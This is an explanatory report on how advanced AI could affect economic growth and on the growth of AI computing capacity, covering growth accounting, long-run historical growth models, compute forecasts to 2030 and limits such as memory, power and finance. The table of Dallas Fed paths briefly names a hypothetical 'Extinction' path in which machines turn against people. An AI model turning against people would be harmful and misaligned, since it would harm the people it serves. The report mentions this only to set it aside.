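# Economic growth under advanced AI: scenarios for output per person and computing capacity

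## How are economic growth and computing capacity measured?

Economic growth is the rise over time in the amount of goods and services an economy produces. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for a century. Economists disagree widely about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect that pace. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US output by less than 2 percent over ten years, while others find it plausible that world output could grow by more than 30 percent every year (Potlogea and Ho, 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux*). *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers much of that range with a single model of the US economy. In its three scenarios, US output in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32.4 percent higher than it would be without AI, depending mainly on how capable AI becomes and how widely people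 use it.

Growth figures such as "less than 2 percent over ten years" and "30 percent every year" need care to compare, because the first describes a level, the second describes a rate, and they concern different territories. Figures for computing capacity also differ in what they measure, since some count chips and others add an allowance for better software.

### Output and what goes into it

*Gross domestic product (GDP)*, a glossary entry from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, defines GDP as the value of final goods and services produced within the country. Counting only final goods and services prevents double counting, since the price of a loaf of bread already includes the flour. Real GDP is adjusted for inflation, and dividing it by the population gives real GDP per capita.

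Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. It usually moves with GDP per capita, but the two can diverge. If machines let half of all workers retire and total output stayed the same, output per worker would double while output per person would not change.

GDP misses or misstates some of AI's economic effects. Korinek and colleagues point out that it largely excludes AI's use in household production, so an evening of free tutoring from a chatbot hardly counts. The International Monetary Fund's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) adds that firms often record the cost of training large models as a running expense instead of an investment. As a result, GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it counts the huge spending on equipment, and understate the productivity gains that spread later.

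Growth accounting splits the growth of output per worker into its sources. One is capital deepening, a rise in the machines, buildings and computers that each worker has. The remainder is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured capital and labour do not account for. Economists weight capital deepening by the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to owners of capital. If markets pay capital what it contributes, and capital earns 40 percent of income, then 1 percent more capital adds about 0.4 percent to output. For a US economy without AI, the assumptions of Korinek and colleagues give:

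growth of output per worker = TFP growth + capital share × growth of capital per worker

1.67 percent = 1.0 percent + 0.4 × 1.67 percent

Capital deepening contributes 0.67 percentage points here, but it depends on TFP growth. Investment rises with output, so a more productive economy also accumulates more capital per worker. This is why 1 percent TFP growth can support 1.67 percent growth in output per worker. Without TFP growth, each extra machine per worker would add less output than the one before, and growth from capital deepening would fade.

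According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), labour productivity in US private business outside farming grew by 2.2 percent in 2025. Total factor productivity (TFP) contributed 0.8 percentage points, capital 0.9, and shifts in the age, education and sex of the workforce 0.4 (the figures do not sum to 2.2 because of rounding). In 2024, TFP contributed 1.5 points. Statisticians calculate TFP as the growth left over after counting the other contributions, so it includes the effects of new technology and better management as well as errors in the other measurements. A single year's figure is therefore weak evidence about technology.

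### Levels and growth rates

Growth rates compound, which makes them hard to judge by feel. Doubling times help.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after ten years (today = 100) | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 122 | US output per person over the past century |
| 4.7% | 15 | 158 | US GDP in 1999, the fastest year of the dot-com boom |
| 15% | 5 | 405 | US GDP in 2030 in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues |
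| 30% | under 3 | 1,379 | The usual threshold for explosive growth |

Anthropic, the AI company whose institute published the model, gives 4.5 years for the extreme scenario in a companion page, *What will our economic future look like?* This differs slightly because the modelled rate is 15.4 percent and Korinek and colleagues state it as a logarithmic change.

Growth rates can also be converted into years of ordinary growth. The economist Matt Clancy, quoted in AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, does this for growth of 20 percent per person. Ten years at that rate would equal about 90 years of progress at 2 percent, enough to go "from covered wagons to rocket ships". The conversion helps readers judge whether 90 years of factories, permits and inventions would fit into ten. It also works for small gains. In the modest scenario of Korinek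 and colleagues, the 1.6 percent gain by 2030 equals ten extra months of ordinary growth.

A technology can raise the level of output once or raise its growth rate permanently. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post, reports an illustrative calculation by the economist Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour and GDP rises by 19 percent. Spread over twenty years, that gain adds nearly 0.9 percentage points to annual growth, and then the extra growth stops. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise treats a forecast gain of 7 percent over ten years as temporary, with an extra 0.68 percent a year until 2036 and the historical trend afterwards. Fifty years from the start, a country would still be 7 percent richer than without AI, compared with 40 percent richer if the extra growth had continued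 throughout.

While a one-off gain is under way, the growth rate alone can't distinguish it from a lasting one. The contribution of total factor productivity (TFP) to US labour productivity growth changed by 0.7 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, as much as the full yearly effect in the 7 percent forecast. Very fast growth can also be temporary. The extreme scenario's 15 percent is the growth rate in the twelve months to 2030, when the model ends.

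Growth could also keep speeding up. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe an economy in which machines can build more machines without human help. If each machine builds the same number of new ones every year, output grows at a steady, possibly very high, rate. If the machines also get better at building, the growth rate rises, so the robots "double their numbers in year one, triple their numbers in year two".

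### Tasks and the elasticity of substitution

Most economic research on AI uses a task model, in which people or machines perform the many tasks that make up output. In Anthropic's example of a nurse's work, AI might chart a patient's vital signs itself (automation) and help the nurse draft discharge instructions faster (augmentation), but it cannot bathe the patient. The hospital's overall gain depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists measure with a number called the elasticity of substitution.

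A hypothetical country makes only houses. Half of its 100 workers draw plans and the other half build, and together they finish 100 houses a year. AI then makes planning ten times as productive, and workers move to wherever they are most useful. If every house needs one plan and a fixed amount of building work, neither can replace the other, so the elasticity of substitution between them is zero. Output then rises to 182 houses a year. Even if plans took no labor, output could reach only 200, with all 100 workers building.

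If better plans can save some work on site, the country builds more houses. With an elasticity of 0.5, the standard formula gives 231 houses after the tenfold improvement and 400 when plans cost nothing. Better software cannot raise output above 400 because building is a weak link, meaning an essential task that has not improved. With an elasticity of one, output has no upper limit. A tenfold improvement yields 316 houses and a hundredfold improvement yields 1,000. With an elasticity of two, the tenfold improvement yields 550 because planning can replace most of the building. An elasticity that high makes little sense for houses, but it may fairly describe two ways to answer a customer's question.

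So it matters a great deal whether the number is above or below one, and the evidence is inconclusive. Korinek and colleagues choose 0.5 but acknowledge that published estimates fall on both sides of one. In the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Potlogea and Ho report results from a model whose default setting corresponds to about 0.6.

Trammell and Korinek apply the same concept to a different pair, capital and labour in the economy as a whole. They put today's elasticity between the two at one or lower, so adding machines without workers soon runs into limits. Their central question is whether AI will raise it enough for capital to drive growth on its own. The two elasticities can differ a good deal. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, a machine can completely replace a worker within a given task, but the tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

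### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the capacity to perform calculations. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication, and rate a chip by how many it can perform per second. Chips differ so much that a plain count would be misleading, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts them into equivalents of one standard product, Nvidia's H100, which can on paper perform 1,979 trillion low-precision (8-bit) operations per second. A chip with twice that specification counts as two. By this measure, the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Companies sometimes report electrical power instead. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts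 a year later.

Better software lets developers reach the same result with fewer calculations. If a new training method needs a third of the operations of the old one, the same chips can do the work of three times as many running the old method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* therefore defines effective compute as physical training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate the growth of effective compute from three trends of the past decade. Each year, compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year.

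The software factor is by far the least certain of the three. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts it at 16 to 60 times a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. With that range in the same multiplication, effective compute would grow 60-fold to 225-fold a year. The two software figures measure somewhat different things, because the MIRI analysis includes the later stages of training and tracks how little compute developers need to match an existing capability, which is easier than reaching it first. A forecast in effective compute therefore combines a moderately uncertain hardware estimate with a software estimate that could be off by a factor of ten or more.

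Even an accurate figure for computing capacity does not measure the work done with it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides developers' chip use into research, training and inference (running finished models). Only inference serves customers directly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), compute used for experiments raises the efficiency multiplier and compute used for training produces the models, so a developer can add many chips without giving customers more answers. Genewein and colleagues give two other reasons why more capacity may not mean more work done: more advanced models may need much more compute for each task, and rivals, such as attackers and defenders of computer networks, may use up new capacity against each other.

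*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second. By that rough measure, 15 million H100-equivalents match about 30 million brains, a number equal to nearly a fifth of the US labour force. This does not make the chips equivalent to 30 million extra workers, because they reach their rated speed only at low precision and under ideal conditions, many of them are used for research and training, and the comparison assumes software as efficient as a brain at every job.

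### Double-digit and explosive growth

Writers on AI use different thresholds for fast growth and apply them to different quantities. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects predictions of GDP growth of 10 percent or more in advanced economies, including one of 10 to 15 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. "Explosive growth" normally refers to the whole world. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines it as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the sum of all countries' output. Erdil and Besiroglu use a stricter definition, which requires real gross world product to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year and so excludes rebounds from disasters. Ajeya Cotra, in work for the foundation Open Philanthropy, uses a somewhat lower threshold, defining "transformative AI"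 as AI that drives world growth of about 20 to 30 percent.

| Source | Threshold or rate | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| OODA Loop | 10% or more | GDP, advanced economies |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15.4% in 2030 | GDP, United States |
| Cotra, for Open Philanthropy | about 20–30% | GDP, world |
| Davidson | over 30% | GDP, world |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | over 30% above the previous peak | GDP, world |

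Unlike Clancy's 20 percent, none of these rates is per person. The distinction matters a great deal at ordinary growth rates, since population growth accounts for a sizeable part of the world's 3 percent. It matters very little at explosive rates. If population grows by 1 percent a year, 30 percent growth in total output is still almost 29 percent growth per person. AI systems that do the work of employees add to output without adding to the population, so GDP per capita includes their full contribution.

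The difference between one country and the world does not shrink in this way. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Clancy in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu notes that double-digit growth has occurred many times as poorer countries caught up by adopting technology that richer ones already had. Potlogea and Ho compare a simulated world growth rate of 12 percent with the peak years of East Asian economies in the twentieth century. The rates match, but those economies could import machines and methods from abroad, and there is no richer economy for the world as a whole to catch up with.

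## What does the historical record of output per person imply?

US real GDP per capita has grown by about 1.9 percent a year since 1870, roughly an eighteenfold increase. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, 2025) points out that this pace held through two world wars, the Great Depression, and the arrival of electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer. If AI affects growth as those earlier technologies did, growth will stay near 2 percent.

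By contrast, growth in world output has accelerated over the past ten thousand years. By Davidson's figures, the annual growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, which it had reached by about 1400, and then only a few hundred years to reach 3 percent. The doubling time of output fell from about 2,300 years to 230, and then to 23. Another tenfold increase would bring growth to 30 percent a year, which would happen within decades if the pattern simply continued.

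The long record of world output differs from the record of output per person because most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so growth in world output was mostly growth in population. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) starts its series in 10,000 BC with 4 million people producing $400 each (in 1990 dollars), and output per person stayed close to that level for most of the next twelve thousand years. The long record therefore helps predict future output per person only when combined with an explanation of why growth accelerated.

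The fastest sustained national growth came from East Asian economies catching up with richer ones. Davidson notes that even China never sustained more than 10 percent a year, a rate that doubles output in about seven years. Explosive growth, at 30 percent a year, would be three times as fast, without richer countries to copy. Davidson does not think this rules out explosive growth, because the growth rates of 1400 and 1900 were also far above anything earlier. This is a fair argument against calling 30 percent growth impossible, but it gives no reason to expect it.

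### Why growth sped up and then stopped speeding up

The best-known explanation comes from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which models a society with a fixed amount of land, where population grows whenever income rises above subsistence. A better crop then ends up feeding more people instead of making each person richer. If land accounts for a third of output, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports 3 percent more people.

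Kremer also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so a population with twice as many inventors gets twice as many inventions for everyone. Technology therefore grows at a rate proportional to population. Population follows technology, so it obeys the same rule:

population growth rate = constant × population

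This kind of growth is called hyperbolic. Exponential growth keeps the same rate, whereas the rate of hyperbolic growth rises as output rises, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

Kremer tested the rule on population estimates running from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth a year. For 1500, when the world had 425 million people, the rule gives growth of 0.22 percent, and the estimates show 0.25 percent. For 1960 it gives 1.6 percent, while actual growth was 2.0 percent. For today's population of more than 8 billion it gives over 4 percent, but actual growth is about 1 percent.

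The rule stopped working because richer families had fewer children. Davidson dates this change, the demographic transition, to about 1880 in developed countries. Before then, more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. Afterwards, extra output made people richer but not more numerous, which broke the loop. Growth of output per person in the leading economies has been roughly constant since about 1900, which fits this account.

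Kremer also has evidence that does not depend on fitting a curve. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions, with more people, should have advanced faster. By 1500, the regions' ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by land area, from the Old World down to Flinders Island, where the inhabitants had died out. Chance alone would produce that match once in 120 tries. But five regions is a small sample, and they differed in more than size. For example, a larger landmass also offers more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which would produce the same ranking.

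A rival explanation for the end of the acceleration is that ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson examined this and concluded that falling birth rates mattered more. In the growth models he studied, growth would have kept accelerating if population had continued to respond to output, even with research getting harder at the observed pace. Davidson is not certain, because the conclusion comes from models and no one can observe the alternative history. The cause matters for AI because machines could make up for a shortage of researchers but might not make ideas easier to find.

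### What the fitted curves predict

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a hyperbolic curve for world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They apparently meant the date as a joke. The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and, by Roodman's account, had halved by 2020. Later researchers studied output instead of population and used more careful methods.

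*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of world output as three eras of steady exponential growth rather than one smooth curve. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and has doubled every 6.3 years under industry. The model's average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. Hanson then asked what would happen if another era sped up growth by as much as the earlier ones had.

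Roodman kept the smooth acceleration but added random shocks, so a plague or war in one century affects later centuries. He fitted this model to world output since 10,000 BC and simulated thousands of possible histories.

| Source | Pattern | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population growth rises with population | Infinite population in November 2026 |
| Hanson | Separate eras of exponential growth | A new era, probably within a century, in which output doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
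| Roodman | Growth rises with output, with random shocks | Infinite output in 2047, give or take 16 years |

Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops applying at some point, because new ideas take time to spread and resources run out. When he added natural resources that growth can deplete, the model predicted a collapse instead of an explosion. He concludes that growth which feeds on itself is unstable and could lead to either one.

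Recent growth has been slower than either model implies. In Hanson's model, the industrial era overtakes the farming era in 2020, and world output grows about 5.5 percent a year at that halfway point. Actual world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing less than 4 percent a year. Davidson finds that smoothly accelerating models put current growth at about 7 percent. When he adjusted such a model to start from the actual rate, explosive growth arrived about 40 years later.

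### Poor data and sudden jumps

The ancient figures are rough. Estimates of population before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled the most widely used population series, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman's output figures for early periods are largely population multiplied by an assumed income per person.

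Kremer replies that random errors would hide the pattern instead of creating it. If an estimate for some year is too low, growth after that year looks too fast, so small populations would appear to grow quickly. He also found the pattern in three other sets of estimates, and in the data after 200 BC alone. Prehistoric growth rates were certainly tiny, even if their exact values are uncertain.

These replies show that growth is much faster now than in prehistory, but they are weaker evidence that it accelerated steadily in between. In Kremer's own table, world population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 200 BC, and more slowly for the next twelve centuries. Davidson accepts that growth may not have accelerated between 5000 BC and 1500. If so, the long record consists of a few jumps, and a curve fitted to them has little predictive value.

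Roodman's own test supports the idea of jumps. He fitted his model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the years to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. When he repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, actual output was again above the 90th percentile, so the industrial revolution was more than an ordinary fluctuation around a smooth trend.

Ben Garfinkel takes the objection further in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, citing radiocarbon evidence that farming, too, brought distinct accelerations in different regions. He finds it implausible that a single equation could describe such a varied history. In a comment on the post, Roodman grants that growth may have sped up in episodes, but argues that critics test too strict a relationship when they ask whether growth rises in exact proportion to output. He estimates that each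 doubling of world output raises the growth rate by nearly half, and even a weaker link would produce acceleration without limit.

Roodman also replies that past jumps are no reason to rule out another. Hanson's model consists only of jumps, and its forecast is the most extreme. But Hanson has only two transitions to work from, to farming and to industry, and in Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* he calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor". Two poorly measured events are not enough to infer how large a third would be, or whether one will come. Roodman himself gives significant weight to the possibility that all the jumps are in the past.

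### Davidson's case that AI could restore the loop

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy remains the fullest argument for applying this history to AI. If AI and robots could do any job a person can do, at lower cost, an economy could use its output to build more of them, much as more food once led to more people. The added AI systems would find more ideas, which would raise output and pay for still more AI systems.

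An example from Roodman shows why such a loop accelerates. An economy has one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Twice as much labour, equipment and skill would double output, because the economy could build a copy of every workplace. Technology that is twice as good doubles output again, to four units. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by four units, from two to six, and output grows ninefold, from 4 to 36, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

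The example leaves out how new ideas get harder to find. Davidson includes this and still gets accelerating growth for realistic parameter values, as long as AI can replace people in research as well as in production. If people remain essential for part of the work, the loop is weaker and growth may not accelerate.

In June 2021, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent. He reached this by combining two judgements:

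- a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time
- a chance of more than one third that such AI then leads to explosive growth

An appendix to the same report gives a higher overall figure of about 30 percent. Davidson doubted that explosive growth would come before about 2040, because economic data showed no sign of it. He also considered stagnation highly plausible if such AI does not arrive, since slower population growth means fewer new researchers.

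The judgement about AI's arrival is the most out of date, because Davidson made it more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Someone who is now sure that such AI will arrive well before 2100 would get more than one third from the same calculation, without changing any view about economics. The judgement about AI's effect on growth is harder to update, because no economy has yet had machines that can replace workers in general.

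Other economists have drawn different conclusions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Erdil and Besiroglu, who gave a 50 percent chance of explosive growth by the end of the century, and William Nordhaus, who concluded from economic data that even 20 percent growth was at least a hundred years away.

### The Dallas Fed's four paths

Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas show the range of opinion in a chart the bank published in June 2025. It plots US GDP per capita since 1870 and extends it to 2050 along four paths. The growth rates they give for the two moderate paths imply the following.

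| Path | Assumption | GDP per capita in 2050, compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Past trend | AI keeps growth at its historical rate | about 63% higher |
| Modest boost | AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year for ten years | about 68% higher |
| Benign singularity | Machines become able to produce everything, and scarcity ends | rises without limit |
| Extinction | Machines turn against people | zero |

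The two extreme lines are hypothetical, and Wynne and Derr see little evidence for giving either much weight. They consider the modest boost more reasonable. It would make Americans about 3 percent richer in 2050 than the past trend would, a difference of a few thousand dollars per person, or about a year and a half of ordinary growth.

That difference is small largely because the chart uses 0.3 points, the bottom of a range by economists at Goldman Sachs, who put AI's contribution at 0.3 to 3.0 points a year for a decade, with a median of 1.5. The median would make Americans about 16 percent richer in 2050 than they would be on the past trend, and the top of the range about 34 percent richer. The chart has no line for either, although most of the serious disagreement about AI and growth concerns outcomes between a barely visible gain and unlimited wealth.

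The chart also has no path on which growth simply slows down, although Davidson thought such a slowdown quite likely without advanced AI.

### What a trend can settle

Growth trends are most useful for forecasting over short periods. A forecast of 2 percent growth made when electricity or the computer arrived would have been about right on average over the following decades. So past growth is a sensible starting point for the next few years, and anyone who expects a sharp break needs to explain what makes AI different. Davidson gives more weight to the recent record for near-term forecasts and to the ten-thousand-year record for distant ones.

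But the US trend does not show what growth would have been without new technology. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, suggests that successive great inventions may have kept growth from slowing. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023), Jones finds that rising levels of education and a rising share of investment going into ideas have added to US growth since the 1950s. These contributions are also temporary, because neither education levels nor the share of investment going into ideas can rise forever.

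If those supports fade, AI could have a large effect that would not be visible in the trend line. Suppose growth would fall to 1 percent a year without AI, and AI keeps it at 1.9 percent. By 2050 Americans would be about 26 percent richer than without AI, but output per person on the Dallas Fed chart would simply continue its past trend.

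## How fast is AI computing capacity growing, and what limits it?

US output per person grows by about 2 percent a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. By the end of that year, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). (Epoch AI's January 2026 figure of 15 million is close to its current estimate for September 2025.) Installing chips takes a few weeks to several months, so probably only 12 to 16 million were running at the end of the year.

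Growth in AI computing capacity has slowed since the surge that followed ChatGPT's release. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a higher rate of 3.3-fold a year, but that rate is for the total stock of computing capacity since 2022 and so includes the 2023 surge. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

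The stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, which means that companies sold about 13 million that year. If sales rose 2.5-fold again in 2026, they would reach about 33 million and bring the stock to about 53 million by the end of the year. Sales growth may be slowing further, though Epoch AI finds the evidence statistically insignificant and notes that Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation of chips, Rubin, by July. Sales of Google's chips show no slowdown. Their supplier, Broadcom, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

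Nearly all these figures come from one institute, Epoch AI, which derives them from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI says in *AI Chip Sales* that most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. An error of that size matters little when growth is this fast, because it amounts to about five months of sales growth.

### Spending, chips and software

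Two things determine how much computing power companies buy in a year: how much they spend and how much each dollar buys.

growth of capacity sold = growth of spending × growth of performance per dollar

2.5 = 1.7 × 1.49

Capital spending by the largest cloud companies is growing by a factor of 1.7 a year. Chip performance per dollar is improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, for which Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but performs about 200 times as well, so a dollar buys 37 times as much performance. The gains are uneven. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

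William Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), estimated that computer performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, with a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War. Genewein and colleagues report that compute per dollar has grown 1.5-fold a year for six decades, a total gain of nearly 40 billion-fold. Today's rate, 1.49-fold a year, is essentially the same. The AI boom differs from this older trend because spending is also growing by 70 percent a year, and it cannot keep growing that fast for nearly as long as chips have kept improving.

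Software is the third factor. Genewein and colleagues conservatively assume that it improves the efficiency of running models threefold a year, the same gain as for training them. Even if investment in hardware stopped growing, better chips and software would cut the compute cost of a given job at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

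AI hardware may be improving faster than the standard measure, H100-equivalents, shows. That measure counts arithmetic operations, but running an AI agent, a model that works through a long task by itself, also depends on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

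### Three cases for 2030

Growth in AI compute to 2030 depends mostly on investment. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. The table starts from that level and varies only the spending afterwards. It assumes that performance per dollar keeps rising by 50 percent a year, that world output grows by 3 percent a year, and that no chips retire.

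| Case | AI investment after 2026 | AI investment in 2030 | Share of world output | Compute stock, end of 2030 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | stays flat | $1 trillion | 0.8% | 460 million |
| Middle | grows 30% a year | $2.9 trillion | 2.3% | 970 million |
| High | grows 70% a year | $8.4 trillion | 6.7% | 2.3 billion |

The low case still gives 23 times as much compute as at the end of 2025, because the trillion dollars spent each year buys better chips than the year before. If investment crashed, halving in 2027 and staying at that level, the stock would end lower, at about 260 million before subtracting worn-out chips.

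Better software could matter more than the difference between these cases. If software improves threefold a year, it will multiply effective compute by 81 over four years, while the high case has only five times as much hardware as the low one. Even in the low case, with flat spending, effective compute would then grow about 700-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Genewein and colleagues think a 1,000-fold rise by the end of the decade is possible. But if software improved by only 50 percent a year, effective compute in the low case would rise about 44-fold.

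The high case cannot last long after 2030. If AI investment grows by 70 percent a year and world output by 3 percent, the share of output going to AI rises by about 65 percent a year. At that rate it would rise from 0.9 percent in 2026 to more than 25 percent by 2033, roughly the share the world now invests in everything, including housing, roads and factories. In 2036 it would exceed total output. The share has to level off well before then, after which AI investment can grow only as fast as the economy. With 3 percent economic growth and chips that improve by 50 percent a year, yearly sales of computing power would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

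Computing capacity could keep growing at today's pace through the 2030s only if AI sped up economic growth, which would then pay for more chips. Anyone who forecasts this is therefore already assuming that the economy will accelerate, so it would be circular to use the forecast as evidence that it will.

The leading AI developers will meet this limit sooner than the industry as a whole. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world total. This was possible because most AI chips still serve other users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. They hold 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after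 five. After that, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if the world total nearly quadruples too. With chips improving by 49 percent a year, investment would then have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030.

### What could hold the build-out back sooner

The money available ultimately limits computing capacity, but physical supply can limit it first, as it did in 2026. By May, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year, although better chips normally make computing cheaper. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

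**Chip fabrication.** An AI chip combines a processor, made on the most advanced production lines, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins the two in a specialised packaging process. Processor output has been able to rise quickly. Broadcom's shipments of Google chips grew by about 65 percent in one quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000, and more powerful designs accounted for the rest of the doubling in computing power shipped. However, one company's quarter is weak evidence about the whole industry. Heavy dependence on Taiwan also leaves production vulnerable to sudden disruption.

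**Memory** was the tightest limit in 2026. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) treats high-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck for the whole industry and uses projected memory shipments to work out how many chips companies can make. SiliconANGLE (2026), a trade publication, reported a projection that spending on memory for AI servers would rise from $35–40 billion in 2025 to $175–190 billion in 2027. Part of that increase reflects higher prices rather than more computing. Memory's share of the parts cost of a standard server rose from about 30 percent to 65–70 percent in two years. If the other parts cost the same as before, the memory in each server now costs four to five times as much.

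**Power.** Epoch AI estimated that the chips in its January 2026 count would draw over 10 gigawatts. Cooling, networking and other equipment bring the total to about 20 gigawatts. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so $1 trillion pays for about 26 gigawatts. At that price, the low case needs about 150 gigawatts by the end of 2030, the middle case 260 and the high case 520. The low case looks demanding but feasible if data centres spread over many countries. The high case would require the world to add about as much electricity supply in five years as the United States uses today, which is about 500 gigawatts on average.

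These figures already allow for more efficient chips. OpenAI ran about 500,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt in 2023 and about 900,000 in 2025.

**Construction.** Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. If investment grows by 70 percent a year, companies must start building sites now for about three times as much equipment as they are currently installing, before they know whether there will be demand for it. Individual sites are still getting larger. The biggest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta plans one of 3.7 million by January 2028.

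**Finance.** Until recently, the large cloud companies paid for data centres with cash from their ordinary business. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Beyond that point, further growth depends on savings, lenders and shareholders. Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI concluded in August, from a study of Anthropic, that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's revenue supports this conclusion, having risen from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, the company was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. But lenders' willingness to fund such spending depends on revenue continuing to grow at a pace that no company of this size has managed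 before.

Together, the constraints make the middle case more plausible than the high one. Memory makers and utilities can add capacity, so shortages of memory and electricity are more likely to delay growth than to end it. Whether investors will put in several trillion dollars a year depends on how much customers pay for the results.

### The falling price of AI performance

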